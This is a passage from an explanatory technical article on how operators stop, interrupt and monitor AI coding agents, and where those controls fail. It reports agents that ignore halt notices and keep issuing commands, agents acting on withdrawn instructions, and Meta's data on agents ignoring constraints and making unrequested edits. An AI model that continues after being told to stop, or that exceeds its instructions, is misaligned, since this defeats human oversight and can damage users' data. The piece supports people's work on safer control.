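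The user may see no sign of such a failure. ConnectOnion's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation* describes a test in which an operator pressed Stop during a 120-second wait command. The chat window promptly showed the tool as interrupted, but the shell and its child process were still running. Joshi's harness had a similar fault when it ran a single request without an interactive session. After Ctrl+C during a 30-second command, it immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command finished and took effect in all three trials.

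A signal sent to the process group does not reach every process the agent uses. A process can leave the group, and a database server that was already running was never in it.

### Jobs on other machines

Operating system signals work only within one machine. If the agent has asked a build server to run a job, killing the local command that submitted the job does not stop the job itself. Even the server's cancel button may fail to stop it. In *CI or CD process does not receive SIGTERM on termination*, a GitLab user reports that the web page showed a job as cancelled while its process kept running and logged none of the signals it was listening for.

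Under the protocols that connect agents to outside services, a cancellation is a request. One of these is the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. According to *Airlock*, a service that receives a cancellation under this protocol "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Under A2A, which agents use to give each other tasks, the receiving agent tries to cancel the task but does not guarantee success.

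A remote stop is more dependable when the running task regularly contacts the server. Khan also tested Temporal, a system that records each step of a long job so that the job can continue after a crash. A task that regularly reported to the server received the cancellation and did nothing further. Without these reports, the same task still completed its effect after it appeared cancelled to the caller.

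When an agent runs on a provider's servers, the stop request must first reach the process running it. According to Helix Agents' *Interrupt and Resume*, earlier versions of the framework kept the list of running agents in one process's memory, so an interrupt that arrived at another process failed. Version 7 writes a durable interrupt request to a shared store, where the process running the agent finds it at its next checkpoint. If the agent does not acknowledge the request within about ten seconds, the user's program receives a timeout error, but the request remains in force. After a timeout, the user therefore cannot assume that the agent has stopped or that it will keep running.

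Helix Agents distinguishes this interrupt from an abort, which ends the run as a failure. An interrupt also reaches subagents, and the documentation sets a target of stopping the whole hierarchy in under one second. The framework then discards the unfinished step and returns to the last checkpoint, so the agent can repeat the step when it resumes. This restores the framework's own records, but it doesn't undo an email sent during the step, and the agent may send it again. Khan observed similar repetition in LangGraph, where an action placed before an approval request ran again after the user approved. Three other frameworks avoided this by recording completed work.

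### What the model learns about the stop

After the command ends, the program has to repair the conversation. An interrupted tool call may have no result, and some model interfaces require one for every call (*Agentao*, 2026). AgentScope creates a substitute result for each pending call and marks it as interrupted by the user. *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes a framework that makes repairs at the start of the next run, before sending the user's new message.

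The wording of a substitute result matters because the model acts on it. Joshi separates calls that never started from calls that started but did not finish. If a crash leaves the outcome uncertain, the model should read "outcome unknown, check before repeating". In *Agentao*, the result of a denied or cancelled call includes an instruction not to attempt the denied action by other means. That instruction is sensible after a refusal, but Joshi counts it as an error to report a stop to the model as a denial when the stop merely closed an approval prompt. If the programmer pressed Esc only to add an instruction, the model might then wrongly conclude that she does not want it to run the tests.

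OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex, according to *Codex App Server*. When a user interrupted a turn, Codex once recorded nothing about the interruption in the history that the model could read. On the next message, the model had no indication that the user had stopped the earlier work and might repeat it, for example by reopening a pull request (a proposal to merge code). OpenAI's *fix: prevent repeating interrupted turns* adds a hidden message that marks the turn as aborted.

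An accurate record helps only if the model uses it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents built on six models on website tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew the request partway through. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions about the goal or the state of the site.

Once the record is complete, the program can accept a new message. It must also handle messages the user typed during the turn. Joshi's rule is that each of these messages reaches the model exactly once, which is hard to ensure when one arrives just as the turn closes.

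### Why typing "stop" is different

The stop control acts on the program, while a typed "stop" is a message the model has to read. Like any steering message, the typed "stop" may have to wait for the running command to finish, and it works only if the model then requests no further actions.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether models obey a notice to halt and issue no more commands. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received the notice while checking the health of a server. It arrived as a message in the conversation in 20 trials and at the end of a command's output in another 20. The models acknowledged the notice in all 20 conversation trials and in none of the output trials, but they did not stop in any of the 40. On average they ran about 2.5 more commands, which was most of the remaining job.

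Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials with the same setup, so compliance varies by model. All three models are now old, and newer ones may stop more reliably. The notice was a formal announcement addressed to automated agents, and a plain request from the user might work better.

Munirathinam then had the surrounding program end the agent loop whenever the halt notice appeared. This stopped the agent in all 120 trials across six models, compared with 23% when the program left the decision to the model. The result is unsurprising because the program never consulted the model, but that is also the advantage of a stop control. A typed message is still useful when the user wants the agent to finish something first.

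### Stopping a database migration halfway

A migration changes the structure or contents of a database to suit a new version of a program. Suppose a shop stores the prices of a million orders in dollars, and a programmer asks the agent to convert them to cents. The agent writes a script that multiplies the prices by 100 in batches of 10,000. Each batch is a transaction, a group of changes that the database applies either completely or not at all. The script commits each batch, making its changes permanent, before starting the next.

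The user presses Esc during batch 38, and the agent ends the script. That batch is an in-flight action, meaning it has started but not finished when the user presses stop. Each batch has its own commit point, which Khan defines as the moment after which the tool can no longer take an action back on its own.

| Part of the work | After she presses Esc |
|---|---|
| The agent's next tool call | Does not start |
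| Batches 1 to 37 | Stay in the database, with 370,000 prices in cents |
| Batch 38 | Normally disappears, unless the request to commit it had already reached the database |
| Batches 39 to 100 | Do not start, so 620,000 prices stay in dollars |
| A deployment the agent had started on another server | Continues until someone cancels it there |

Because the migration to cents didn't finish, the database now has some prices in dollars and others in cents, and nothing in an order shows which unit applies. A stored price of 500 could mean $500 or $5. If the agent ran the script again from the beginning, it would multiply the first 370,000 prices by 100 a second time. An order for $5 would then be stored as 50,000 cents, or $500.

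Stopping is still right if the script is wrong or connected to the wrong database, because every further batch damages another 10,000 orders. But if the script is correct and she is worried only about what the agent will do next, she should let the script finish and then stop the agent. She may have only a few seconds to work out which case she is in.

With a better script, she would not have to make that decision. The script could write the new prices to a separate column and leave the old ones unchanged until the end, so a stop at any point would do no harm. It could also record each completed batch in the same transaction as the prices, which would let a second run continue from batch 38. Putting the whole migration in one transaction would let a stop undo everything, but that transaction could block other changes to the orders while it ran.

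### What a checkpoint restores

Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every user prompt and keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. According to Anthropic, the user can restore the files, the conversation or both. By default, Claude Code deletes the snapshots about 30 days after the session's last snapshot.

The snapshots cover only changes that the agent makes with its file editing tools. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, lists three such tools, which write whole files, edit parts of files and edit notebooks. If the agent changes auth.ts with a shell command such as sed -i, rewinding does not restore it. Rewinding also does not undo most edits by subagents, for which Anthropic recommends the version control system Git. Claude Code also skips files that are links to other files, and it usually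 misses changes made outside the session.

Checkpoints do not cover databases, so rewinding after the interrupted migration would leave the 370,000 converted prices in place. Rewinding could also make them harder to repair. If the agent created the script with its editing tools, restoring the files to a point before her request deletes the script. If she also restores the conversation, the model no longer has any record that the migration began. She should find out which batches are complete before she rewinds anything.

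### Replacing a run without losing its useful work

A stop also leaves unfinished work on the server that runs the model. Before a model writes a reply, the server processes the whole conversation and keeps the intermediate results in memory, in the KV cache. *Serving a Revisable World*, a paper from NVIDIA (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a user who interrupts a coding agent to tell it to keep an existing interface. The server should discard the reply based on the old plan, but the results of processing the project's code are still useful.

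Their system, RETIRE, modifies vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. It gives each attempt at a task a version number, and only the current version has the authority to deliver output or change stored results. When the user changes the plan, RETIRE takes five steps:

1. It makes the new version current, so the server rejects any further output from the old one.
2. It halts the old version's computation at the next safe point.
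3. It finds the completed results that both versions can use and checks that the old version can no longer alter them.
4. It starts the new version from those results.
5. It frees the rest of the old version's memory in the background.

The first step matters because cancelling a request does not remove text already waiting to be delivered. In 18 trials with ordinary cancellation, 170 tokens from the abandoned run still reached the receiving program, while none did with RETIRE.

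RETIRE also started the replacement sooner. With a prompt of 8,192 tokens, 90% of which the old and new versions shared, the median time to the first new token fell from 1,127 to 951 milliseconds. The median reduction across matched pairs of runs was 17.1%. Halting old work sooner reduced the time by 5.6% on its own, and reusing results reduced it by 10.3%. When other work had pushed the shared results out of the ordinary cache, recovery was up to 6.87 times as fast. When the ordinary cache still held everything, RETIRE offered no advantage.

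Zhang and colleagues also replayed the timing of real interruptions from the busiest two minutes in a month of coding-agent use, which contained 24 interruptions in three bursts. Ordinary cancellation delivered 40,499 obsolete tokens, and only three of the nine final versions produced any output before the time limit. RETIRE delivered no obsolete tokens, and all nine produced output. Most users would gain less, because the replay covered the most demanding period in the record and used artificial prompts.

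Saving 176 milliseconds matters little to someone who interrupts an agent once, since she may need 30 seconds to notice the problem. The stronger reason to use versioned execution is that it prevents an abandoned run from delivering anything further. But it applies only to the model server, and Zhang and colleagues leave the agent's own software to handle external actions.

Khan proposes a similar control for those actions, a separate program called SoundGate that every action with an outside effect must pass through. After the user cancels a run, SoundGate blocks any further actions from it. It blocked all the violations Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each write, but Khan designed both the program and the tests. SoundGate also cannot block actions that bypass it. If the migration script requested approval from SoundGate before each batch, SoundGate could block batch 39,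 but it could not reverse the 37 batches already in the database.

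## How the main coding tools provide stop controls

The key that stops a coding agent depends on the tool and its version. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code reference listed only Ctrl+C as an interrupt, and pressing Esc twice edited the previous message. By May 2026, the reference also listed Esc as an interrupt, and pressing it twice restored earlier files or conversation. The Claude Code changelog (Anthropic, 2026) has seven entries dated between 30 October and 10 November. Comparisons of stop controls go out of date quickly, so every row below has its own date except the one for Copilot in VS Code.

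| Tool | As of | How to interrupt | What a new message does | Controls beyond the current turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, terminal | May–Nov 2026 | Esc or Ctrl+C | Enter holds it until the running tool calls finish; Ctrl+Enter sends it at once | A list of background tasks, commands that stop background sessions, and access from a phone |
| Claude Code, cloud session | Nov 2026 | Not checked | Queues until the model reads it | Messages from any signed-in machine |
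| Codex, terminal | Apr–May 2026 | Ctrl+C | Enter steers the current turn; Tab queues for the next | Not checked |
| Copilot, terminal | June 2026 | Not checked | Steers; there is no separate queue | Not checked |
| Copilot, VS Code | Undated | "Stop and Send" | Steers or interrupts, as the user chooses | Not checked |
| Gemini CLI | 2026 | Esc | Not checked | Not checked |
| Cursor, editor | Aug 2025 | Cmd+Enter with a message | Queues by default | Not checked |
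| Cursor, cloud agent | June–Aug 2026 | Stop button | Not checked | A programming interface that cancels runs |
| Devin, terminal | Mar–Apr 2026 | Esc or Ctrl+C | Not checked | A panel for cancelling subagents |
| Replit Agent | Aug 2026 | Pause (Stop in a later edition) | Queues, unless the user pauses first | Not checked |

"Not checked" does not mean that a tool lacks the control.

Product documentation is evidence of what the makers intend a control to do, but it does not measure how fast the control works or how often it fails. Khan's cancellation tests measured this, but on general frameworks rather than these products. A similar test of a coding agent would be simple. The tester could have the agent run a command that writes the time to a file every second, then press stop and compare the last entry with the time when the screen showed that the agent had halted.

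### What happens to a message typed in alarm

Suppose an agent's script is deleting the wrong folder, and the programmer types "stop, wrong folder" and presses Enter. *Codex CLI TUI Shortcuts and Slash Commands* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Enter adds her message to the running turn in Codex. Copilot's terminal version does much the same. GitHub's *Steer agents* describes any input sent while the agent is working as steering, and Copilot handles multiple messages in the order they arrive. In Claude Code, the message reaches the model within the same turn, but only after the script has finished and the folder has been deleted. A typed message is not a reliable way to end a running script in any of these tools.

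Cursor's editor has queued messages by default since at least August 2025. In *1.4 Queueing Bug*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained that version 1.4 queued messages even with the setting off. A reply recommended pressing Cmd+Enter to interrupt the agent and send the message immediately.

Claude Code has a similar shortcut, Ctrl+Enter, but it no longer always interrupts. As of November 2026, Anthropic says the shortcut interrupts the turn and sends the message if the model is only writing a response or is running something that cannot move to the background. If the agent is running a shell command or a subagent, Claude Code moves that work to the background, where it keeps running while the model reads the message. Before version 2.1.281, the shortcut interrupted the turn in both cases. A programmer who learned the old behaviour could now press Ctrl+Enter to stop a script that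 is deleting files, and the script would keep running. Some terminals can't distinguish Ctrl+Enter from Enter, so there the shortcut only queues the message.

The new behaviour makes sense for ordinary steering because she can add a requirement during a ten-minute test run without losing the run. It is a poor choice for an emergency, when she should press Esc.

Claude Code sends queued messages as soon as Esc ends the turn, so a user may first have to press Up to take them back, which takes time while a command is doing damage. As of August 2026, a Replit user who presses Pause can send a message that goes ahead of everything in the queue, so the agent receives the correction before older instructions.

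Codex lets the user send input to the current turn or queue it for the next one. According to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, pressing Tab while the agent works queues text, shell commands or slash commands, which are typed commands that control the program itself. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists /permissions as a slash command. If the user queues it to tighten the agent's permissions, the change does not take effect until the next turn.

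### Commands and subagents that outlive the turn

An interrupt covers the current turn, but an agent may have started work outside it. In Claude Code, the user or the model can move a command to the background. As of November 2026, the program also normally does this itself when a command reaches its time limit, instead of stopping the command. This is convenient for a slow build, but a stuck command can keep using the machine after the agent has moved on to other work.

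Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* recommends the /tasks command, which lists everything running in the background of the current session and lets the user stop each item. Devin has a comparable panel for subagents. According to Cognition, in April 2026 the panel showed each subagent's status, elapsed time and number of tool calls. The time and call count can help the user spot an agent that is repeating work without making progress. For example, a search that has made 200 tool calls in an hour probably needs attention.

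How a background command ends in Claude Code depends partly on what started it. A command started by a foreground subagent ends when that subagent finishes, fails or is interrupted. A command started by the main agent can survive an interrupt, and the user then has to stop it from the /tasks list or exit the program. Child processes can escape a stop signal by detaching themselves from the shell, but on macOS and Linux, exiting Claude Code stops these too.

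Exiting a coding tool does not always stop its agent. As of September 2026, if the user exits Claude Code while background work is running, it prompts the user to choose what to do. One option, "Move to background and exit", frees the terminal but leaves the agent running.

### Agents on the user's own machine

The user can end a local agent's process through the operating system. An ordinary Claude Code session ends when its terminal closes. If the program does not respond to Esc, the user can close the window, kill the process or switch off the computer.

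Background sessions are harder to stop by killing the process. According to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, a separate program called the supervisor runs them, so they continue after the user closes the terminal. If a session's process exits unexpectedly, the supervisor restarts it, so an agent killed from outside may be working again a moment later. But if the user started the session in a terminal and then moved it to the background, the supervisor marks it as stopped when she kills it.

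A restarted session keeps its permission mode, so one launched in the mode that skips approval prompts will still skip them. Shutting down the laptop stops the running processes, but putting it to sleep only pauses them until it wakes.

Automatic restarts can save a night's work after a crash, but they make killing the process by hand an unreliable way to stop a session, because the supervisor can't reliably distinguish a deliberate kill from a crash. The dependable way to stop a background session is through the supervisor, either by pressing Ctrl+X on the screen that lists the sessions or by typing `claude stop` and the session's ID.

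When a Claude Code session's process stops or restarts, its background commands and background subagents carry over to the next process. Deleting the session stops them permanently. Users can make them end with the process every time by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_BG_EXIT_HANDOFF` to 1, but they need to know about this setting before an emergency.

### Agents on a provider's servers

The user of a cloud agent has no local process to kill. As of late November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* describes sessions that run on Anthropic's servers by default and continue after the user closes her laptop. An organisation can also route cloud sessions to its own servers, where its engineers could shut down the machine running a session.

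A user can open a cloud session in a browser or on a phone and give the agent new instructions. They can also message it from the command line of any machine where they are signed in. The command adds the message to the session's queue and exits without waiting for a reply. A company could write a script that sends "stop" to 50 sessions this way, but each model would have to read its message and comply, and the models in Munirathinam's trials usually did not.

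Several functions look like stop controls but are meant for something else. Anthropic describes archiving as a way to take finished work off the session list. The /teleport command copies a cloud session into the user's terminal, so pressing Esc there interrupts the copy and has no effect on the original.

In some cloud sessions, a feature called Auto-fix lets Claude watch a pull request and start work whenever an automated check fails or a reviewer leaves a comment. Interrupting one repair does not turn Auto-fix off, so the next comment can start Claude again. To prevent this, the user has to switch Auto-fix off for that pull request or tell Claude to stop watching it.

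Other software can control Cursor's cloud agents through a programming interface (API). As of June 2026, Arcade's *Cursor Agents*, which describes a toolkit built on this API, lists commands to launch, archive, delete and cancel agents. Cancellation is asynchronous, so the request returns before the run has ended, and the calling program has to keep checking until the service confirms the cancellation. The toolkit comes from an outside company, so it is indirect evidence of what Cursor provides. A team could use the API to cancel many agents from one script, provided the script waits for each confirmation.

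A stop button may also belong to a different company from the one that runs the agent. As of August 2026, clicking stop in the workplace chat service Slack ends any message the agent's app is still streaming and sends the app an `agent_session_stopped` notice. According to Slack's *agent session stopped*, the app must then stop the agent's work, confirm this to the user and update the session's status. If the app ignores the notice, the agent keeps working even though its text has stopped appearing in the chat.

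Users report that provider-side stops sometimes fail. Three threads on Cursor's forum, *The cloud agent is stuck*, *Agent session won't terminate* and McAlister's *Can't stop agent*, describe cloud agents that stayed active after the user clicked Stop. These reports can't establish how common the fault is, but they show that a user who encounters it is left to ask the provider for help.

### Finding the agent at fault

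A programmer running a dozen agents has to find the right one before she can stop it. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* says that people who ran agents in parallel had to manage several terminal tabs and keep a mental list of what needed attention. Agent view shows background sessions on one screen, grouped under headings such as "Needs input", "Working" and "Completed". It was still a research preview in September 2026.

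The screen clearly shows which agents are waiting for her, but it is less useful for spotting one that is doing harm, because an agent deleting the wrong records appears under "Working" like the others. Notifications have the same limitation, since Claude Code sends them when a session needs input, finishes or fails.

The short description beside each session is not independent evidence either, because while an agent works, the text comes from the session's own recent output. It changes at most once every 15 seconds, and a small model rewrites it every few minutes during a long turn. If the agent has misunderstood its task, it will probably describe the wrong work as progress. The programmer can press Space to see a session's latest output, or open the full conversation, but she needs a reason to check that session.

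The damage itself may help her identify the agent responsible. If a strange pull request appears in the project, she can type its number into agent view to find the session working on it. A session started from agent view normally moves into its own copy of the project, called a worktree, before it edits files, so she can trace a ruined file to the agent whose copy contains it. Claude Code's agent teams, an experimental feature in which several sessions share a task list, do not separate their members' files this way. Sumner's agents interfered with one another in this kind of shared folder during the translation of Bun.

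Agent view also leaves out some agents. Sessions open in other terminals do not appear until the user moves them to the background. Subagents and team members do not have their own rows, so after finding the right session, the user may still have to look inside it for the right agent.

### Stopping one agent or all of them

Once she has found the agent, she has to choose a stop with the right reach.

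| Control in Claude Code | What it stops | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Esc in a session | The current turn | Background commands and other sessions |
| Ctrl+X Ctrl+K, pressed twice | The session's background subagents | Other sessions |
| Ctrl+X in agent view, or `claude stop` with an ID | One background session | All other sessions |
| Ctrl+X on a group heading, then a confirmation | Every session in the group, which it also deletes | Sessions in other groups |
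| `claude daemon stop --any` | The supervisor and all the background sessions it runs | Sessions in ordinary terminals, cloud sessions and other machines |

The last of these comes closest to an emergency stop for one computer, but it does not stop sessions that the user started in a terminal and left there. A second configuration directory has its own supervisor and sessions, which she has to stop separately. She also has to omit the `--keep-workers` option, which stops the supervisor but leaves the sessions running so that the next supervisor can reconnect to them.

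Keys work differently in agent view than inside a session. Esc interrupts the agent in a session, but in agent view it closes a panel or leaves the screen while the agents continue. Ctrl+C interrupts the agent in a session opened from agent view, but pressing it twice on an empty prompt only leaves the session, which keeps running. Pressing Ctrl+X twice within two seconds stops the session and deletes it. The conversation stays on the user's disk, but the deletion may remove the working copy that Claude created for the session. Someone who presses Ctrl+X repeatedly in alarm could therefore lose the files needed to see what went wrong.

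If one of 12 agents is misbehaving, stopping all of them interrupts 11 useful jobs, and some may be halfway through a change that is awkward to leave unfinished. But the misbehaving agent keeps acting while the operator works out which one it is. She has time to search if the possible damage is wasted tokens, but if the agent is writing to a live database, she should stop them all and sort out the interrupted jobs afterwards.

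A script could stop every working session in one project without deleting anything. It would find the sessions with `claude agents --json`, which prints the active sessions with their directories and states, and pass each ID to `claude stop`. The user would have to write and test the script beforehand.

### From a phone

People often leave an agent working while away from the computer. Anthropic's *Remote Control* describes a connection between Claude Code on the user's machine and a browser or phone. As of November 2026, the phone shows the session's background subagents and workflows, and stopping one there also stops it on the machine.

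A user can also change the permission mode in the app. According to Anthropic, sessions on the user's own machine offer Manual mode, which makes the agent ask before it edits files or runs most commands. Cloud sessions don't offer Manual mode. Their options are accepting edits automatically, planning only, and auto mode.

Users have less control over Claude Code from a phone than from the keyboard. At the keyboard, a line that begins with an exclamation mark runs as a shell command, so the user could type one that kills a process, but Claude Code passes the same line to the model as a message if it comes from the phone. An interactive session can also continue locally throughout a network outage. If the browser shows "Remote Control disconnected", the user cannot tell whether the agent is still working, and fixing the problem requires someone at the computer.

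Security checks can add a further delay. If an organisation requires trusted devices, users must enrol each phone or browser before using it, and must confirm their identity with a fingerprint, face scan or passkey if they signed in more than 18 hours ago. Confirming takes a few seconds on a user's own phone, but she cannot stop the agent from a colleague's phone without enrolling it first. The check is still reasonable, because anyone who can steer the session can run commands on the user's computer.

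### From an administrator's console

An administrator has to be able to stop agents whose users are asleep, on holiday or no longer with the company. Claude Code's policy settings allow this only in part. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner of the organisation can switch Remote Control off for everyone. This shuts down dedicated Remote Control servers, but an ordinary terminal session only loses its remote connection and keeps running.

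This switch could make an emergency worse. A programmer about to stop a subagent from her phone would lose the connection, while the agent on her computer kept running. The switch may also be slow to take effect, because an open session fetches the organisation's policy only about once an hour.

Cloud sessions have a separate policy, `allow_remote_sessions`, which must be on before a user can send them messages from the command line. Turning it off during an incident would at least block those messages to a runaway session. An administrator should find out what a policy does to work already in progress before using it as a stop control.

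Administrators have finer control over what agents may do in the first place. For example, on 30 October 2026 Anthropic added a setting that prevents Claude Code's file editing tools from writing outside the session's working directories, whatever permission mode the user has chosen. This setting does not halt an agent that is doing damage inside those directories.

### Revoking credentials when the process is out of reach

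If nobody can reach an agent's process, someone may still be able to prevent harm by revoking the credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, that the agent uses to act on outside services. When the owner of a service revokes a token, the service rejects the agent's next request, wherever the agent is running and whether or not its stop button works.

Withdrawing an agent's access is simplest when the agent never holds the credential. In cloud sessions on Anthropic's servers, the user's GitHub credentials stay encrypted outside the virtual machine where the agent works. When the agent pushes code, the request goes through a proxy server, which attaches the credential. Withdrawing the credential there should stop the agent from pushing to GitHub, because the agent cannot have kept a copy. The agent may still have other secrets if the user put them in the session's environment variables.

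On a programmer's own machine, the agent can usually use her credentials, such as a GitHub login, a cloud provider's key or a database password in a configuration file. Deleting the file doesn't cut off access if the agent has already read it. She has to revoke each credential with the service that issued it, so she needs to know which ones the agent could reach. Giving each agent a separate token makes this much easier, because she can cut off one without locking out herself or her other agents.

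Revoking an agent's access to the model should stop the agent at its next request, because the agent loop cannot choose another action without the model. A command that is already running can still finish. In Claude's admin console, an organisation's administrator can choose "Sign out everywhere" to revoke all of one member's sign-ins and enrolled devices. Anthropic presents this as a remedy for a lost or stolen device and does not promise that it halts running agents. It also cannot target only background sessions, because they use the same stored login as the user's other sessions.

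Connections that are already open may also keep working after a credential is revoked. Suppose the migration script that converts prices to cents is running on a cloud agent that does not respond to its stop button. If the shop's administrator changes the database password, most databases will refuse new connections that use the old password but keep the existing one open, so the script can continue with its next batch. To stop the script, the administrator also has to end its connection from within the database.

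## Automatic stops for loops and stalled work

A person has to notice that an agent is stuck before they can stop it or revoke its access. An agent left running overnight can repeat one failed repair until morning. Many tools therefore have rules that automatically halt or redirect the agent. These rules protect mainly against wasted time and money, and they sometimes stop work that was going well.

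### Why agents repeat themselves

The agent loop returns every failure to the model. After a failed repair, the model may propose nearly the same one again because most of its input has not changed. In *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3*, a thread on Google's forum for AI developers, one user says that loops usually start when the agent tries to correct a failed step. Another thread, *Gemini-3-flash fails to translate korean text to japanese text due to endless loop*, gives an example from Gemini CLI. The model found a Korean character in its Japanese translation and tried again. The new version corrected that word but had a Korean character in a different one.

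An agent may also lose track of what it has already tried. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. As a conversation grows, the software replaces older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. By default, Gemini CLI does this when the conversation fills half the window. If the summary omits a failed repair, the model may try it again. Even when the full record remains, a failure from hundreds of messages ago may have little influence on the next attempt.

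A completion check can keep a loop going too. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes Claude Code's /goal command, which lets the user set a condition for finishing. Each time the agent tries to stop, a second model checks the condition and sends the agent back to work if it is not met. This prevents the agent from giving up early. But if the goal is to make the login tests pass and the database they need is not running, no edit to auth.ts will satisfy the check. Anthropic's example goal therefore includes a limit, "stop after 5 tries".

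### Caps on turns, time and spending

A cap stops the agent after a fixed amount of activity, whether or not it is making progress. Koda, an open-source coding agent, allows 200 passes through the agent loop, or 20 for a subagent. Gemini CLI has a similar setting for each session, but the default is unlimited.

A cap on passes does not limit the number of commands, because the model can request several in one pass. The reference page for *maxIterations*, a cap in TanStack's toolkit for AI applications, warns about this and recommends a separate budget for tool calls.

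A time cap allows far fewer attempts at slow work than at fast work. In one hour, an agent can run a four-second command 900 times but a ten-minute test suite only six times. The cap might therefore end a careful repair after six attempts but let a useless loop repeat hundreds of times.

Spending caps measure the loss directly. Each pass of a loop tends to cost more than the last because the model rereads the growing conversation. If a conversation starts at 50,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per pass, the model reads about 5 million tokens over 50 passes, 3.1 million of them in the second half. Provider discounts for recently processed text reduce this effect.

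A limit on calls is no substitute for a limit on spending. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro - Tool Call Looping Bug*, the developer of an application built on Google's model reports loops of up to 37 hours and a day on which 83 calls cost more than £400. That is almost £5 per call, and a cap of 100 calls would not have stopped it. The application was not a coding tool, and the thread does not establish the cause. Gemini CLI has a modest spending safeguard. When the user's quota runs out, it prompts the user by default before drawing on their AI credits.

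Any cap can end useful work. Suppose a user gives an agent five tries to raise a web page's performance score to 90, and the scores are 62, 70, 77, 83 and 88. The agent stops two points short, although a sixth try would probably have reached 90. A person who saw those scores would let the agent continue, but the cap applies regardless of progress.

### Running a loop detector by hand

A loop detector looks for repetition instead of counting all activity. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has one that is on by default and can halt the agent automatically. It examines everything since the last user message for five patterns:

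- The same action produces the same result at least four times.
- The same action ends in an error at least three times.
- The agent sends at least three messages in a row without input from the user or meaningful progress.
- Two different pairs of action and result alternate for at least six cycles.
- The conversation repeatedly exceeds the context window.

The detector treats two actions as matching only if the tool, the content of the action and the model's stated thought are all the same. It ignores details such as timestamps and event numbers. In a 2024 discussion, *Fix/update controller is_stuck()*, OpenHands' developers considered ignoring each command's ID number, since it can make otherwise identical steps look different.

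Crush, another open-source agent, does not use the thought to detect loops. Its detector, *loop_detection.go*, computes a fingerprint for each step from the tool calls and their inputs and outputs. Once the agent has taken ten steps, the detector reports a loop if any fingerprint appears more than five times in the last ten.

Suppose the login tests fail because their database is not running, and the agent keeps rerunning them and getting the same three failures. Suppose also that this output counts as an ordinary result, because the test command itself ran properly, and that OpenHands' four repeats must be consecutive.

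| Step | Model's stated thought | OpenHands: matching steps in a row | Crush: matching steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Run the tests" | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | "Run the tests" | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | "Check once more" | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | "Check once more" | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | "Check once more" | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | "Check once more" | 4, so it reports a loop | 6, but it waits for step 10 |

OpenHands would have reported the loop at step 4 if the model had not reworded its thought at step 3. If the model reworded it at every step, this rule would never apply. Crush would report the loop at step 10 in either case.

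A more realistic agent would edit auth.ts before each test run, making a slightly different change each time. After ten steps it has made five edits and run the tests five times. OpenHands finds no four matching steps in a row, and its rule for alternating pairs does not apply because the edits differ. Crush finds five identical test runs, one short of the six it needs. If the output includes the time the tests took, even those five may not match. The agent can continue until it reaches a cap or somebody interrupts it.

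Gemini CLI's detector seems to have the same weakness. According to Koda, which copied its approach, the detector looks for five consecutive calls with the same tool and arguments, so a cycle of reading, editing and testing never triggers it. Gemini CLI's settings also name one model for loop detection and a larger one for a "double check". This suggests that it also uses a model to judge whether the agent is stuck, which could catch loops that exact matching misses.

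OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to many models, counts repeats differently. It resets a tool's count when the inputs change, but not when the agent uses other tools in between. Its detector would therefore count the repeated test runs even with edits between them. However, agents that are making progress also rerun the same tests after every edit, so a rule broad enough to catch a stuck agent can stop them too.

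### When repetition is the right thing to do

Some tasks require an agent to repeat itself. An agent that checks a ten-minute deployment every 30 seconds may see "pending" about 20 times. If its stated thought also stays the same, OpenHands' first rule would apply at the fourth check, after 90 seconds.

OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes higher thresholds. Its detector warns at ten repeats and blocks the pattern at 20, and a general limit applies at 30. In the deployment example, it would block the agent at the twentieth check, half a minute before the deployment finished. The detector is off by default, and OpenClaw recommends it for smaller models, saying that flagship models rarely need it. A narrower guard, on by default, ends the run if the agent makes the same call three times right after a compaction and gets exactly the same result each time.

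Detectors that look for repeated text make similar mistakes. In *False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a Cursor user asked for an internet address in binary. The correct answer contained a long run of zeros, and Cursor ended the turn on the grounds that the model was stuck. Someone replied that this looked like a false positive and suggested putting the digits in a code block, which worked. Another user, in *How to disable loop detection?*, reports that Cursor ended an agent's attempt at a puzzle game although the agent was not looping. Someone replying in a third thread, *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes only when connected to Gemini models*, acknowledges that the detector sometimes mistakenly stops long tasks with many changes. These threads do not show how often this happens, but long tasks are the ones people are most likely to leave unattended.

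A tool can make a false alarm less disruptive by warning the model before stopping the run. Koda first adds a message telling the model to take a step back, and ends the run only if the repetition returns. If the first alarm was false, it delays the agent by little more than the time it takes to read the message.

Some tools also count failures or refusals. OpenClaw blocks an agent that has called the same unavailable tool ten times, and Claude Code's auto mode falls back to manual approval when its classifier keeps blocking actions. These limits apply even when the agent varies its attempts, as long as the software recognises each failure.

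### A monitor that redirects the agent

*Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that uses a model to find misbehaviour and correct it without involving the user. The system monitors a coding agent that thousands of Meta's developers use through a VS Code extension. To decide what counted as misbehaviour, the team studied hundreds of runs that users had marked "Dislike", then had a model classify nearly 43,000 runs sampled over five weeks.

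| Misbehaviour | What the agent does | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | Ignores a constraint or does a different task | 15.95% |
| Tool call failures | Repeats invalid calls or ignores their failure | 14.02% |
| Unrequested changes | Edits things the user did not ask it to edit | 6.62% |
| Loops | Repeats actions or reasoning with little progress | 5.21% |
| At least one of these | | 29.2% |

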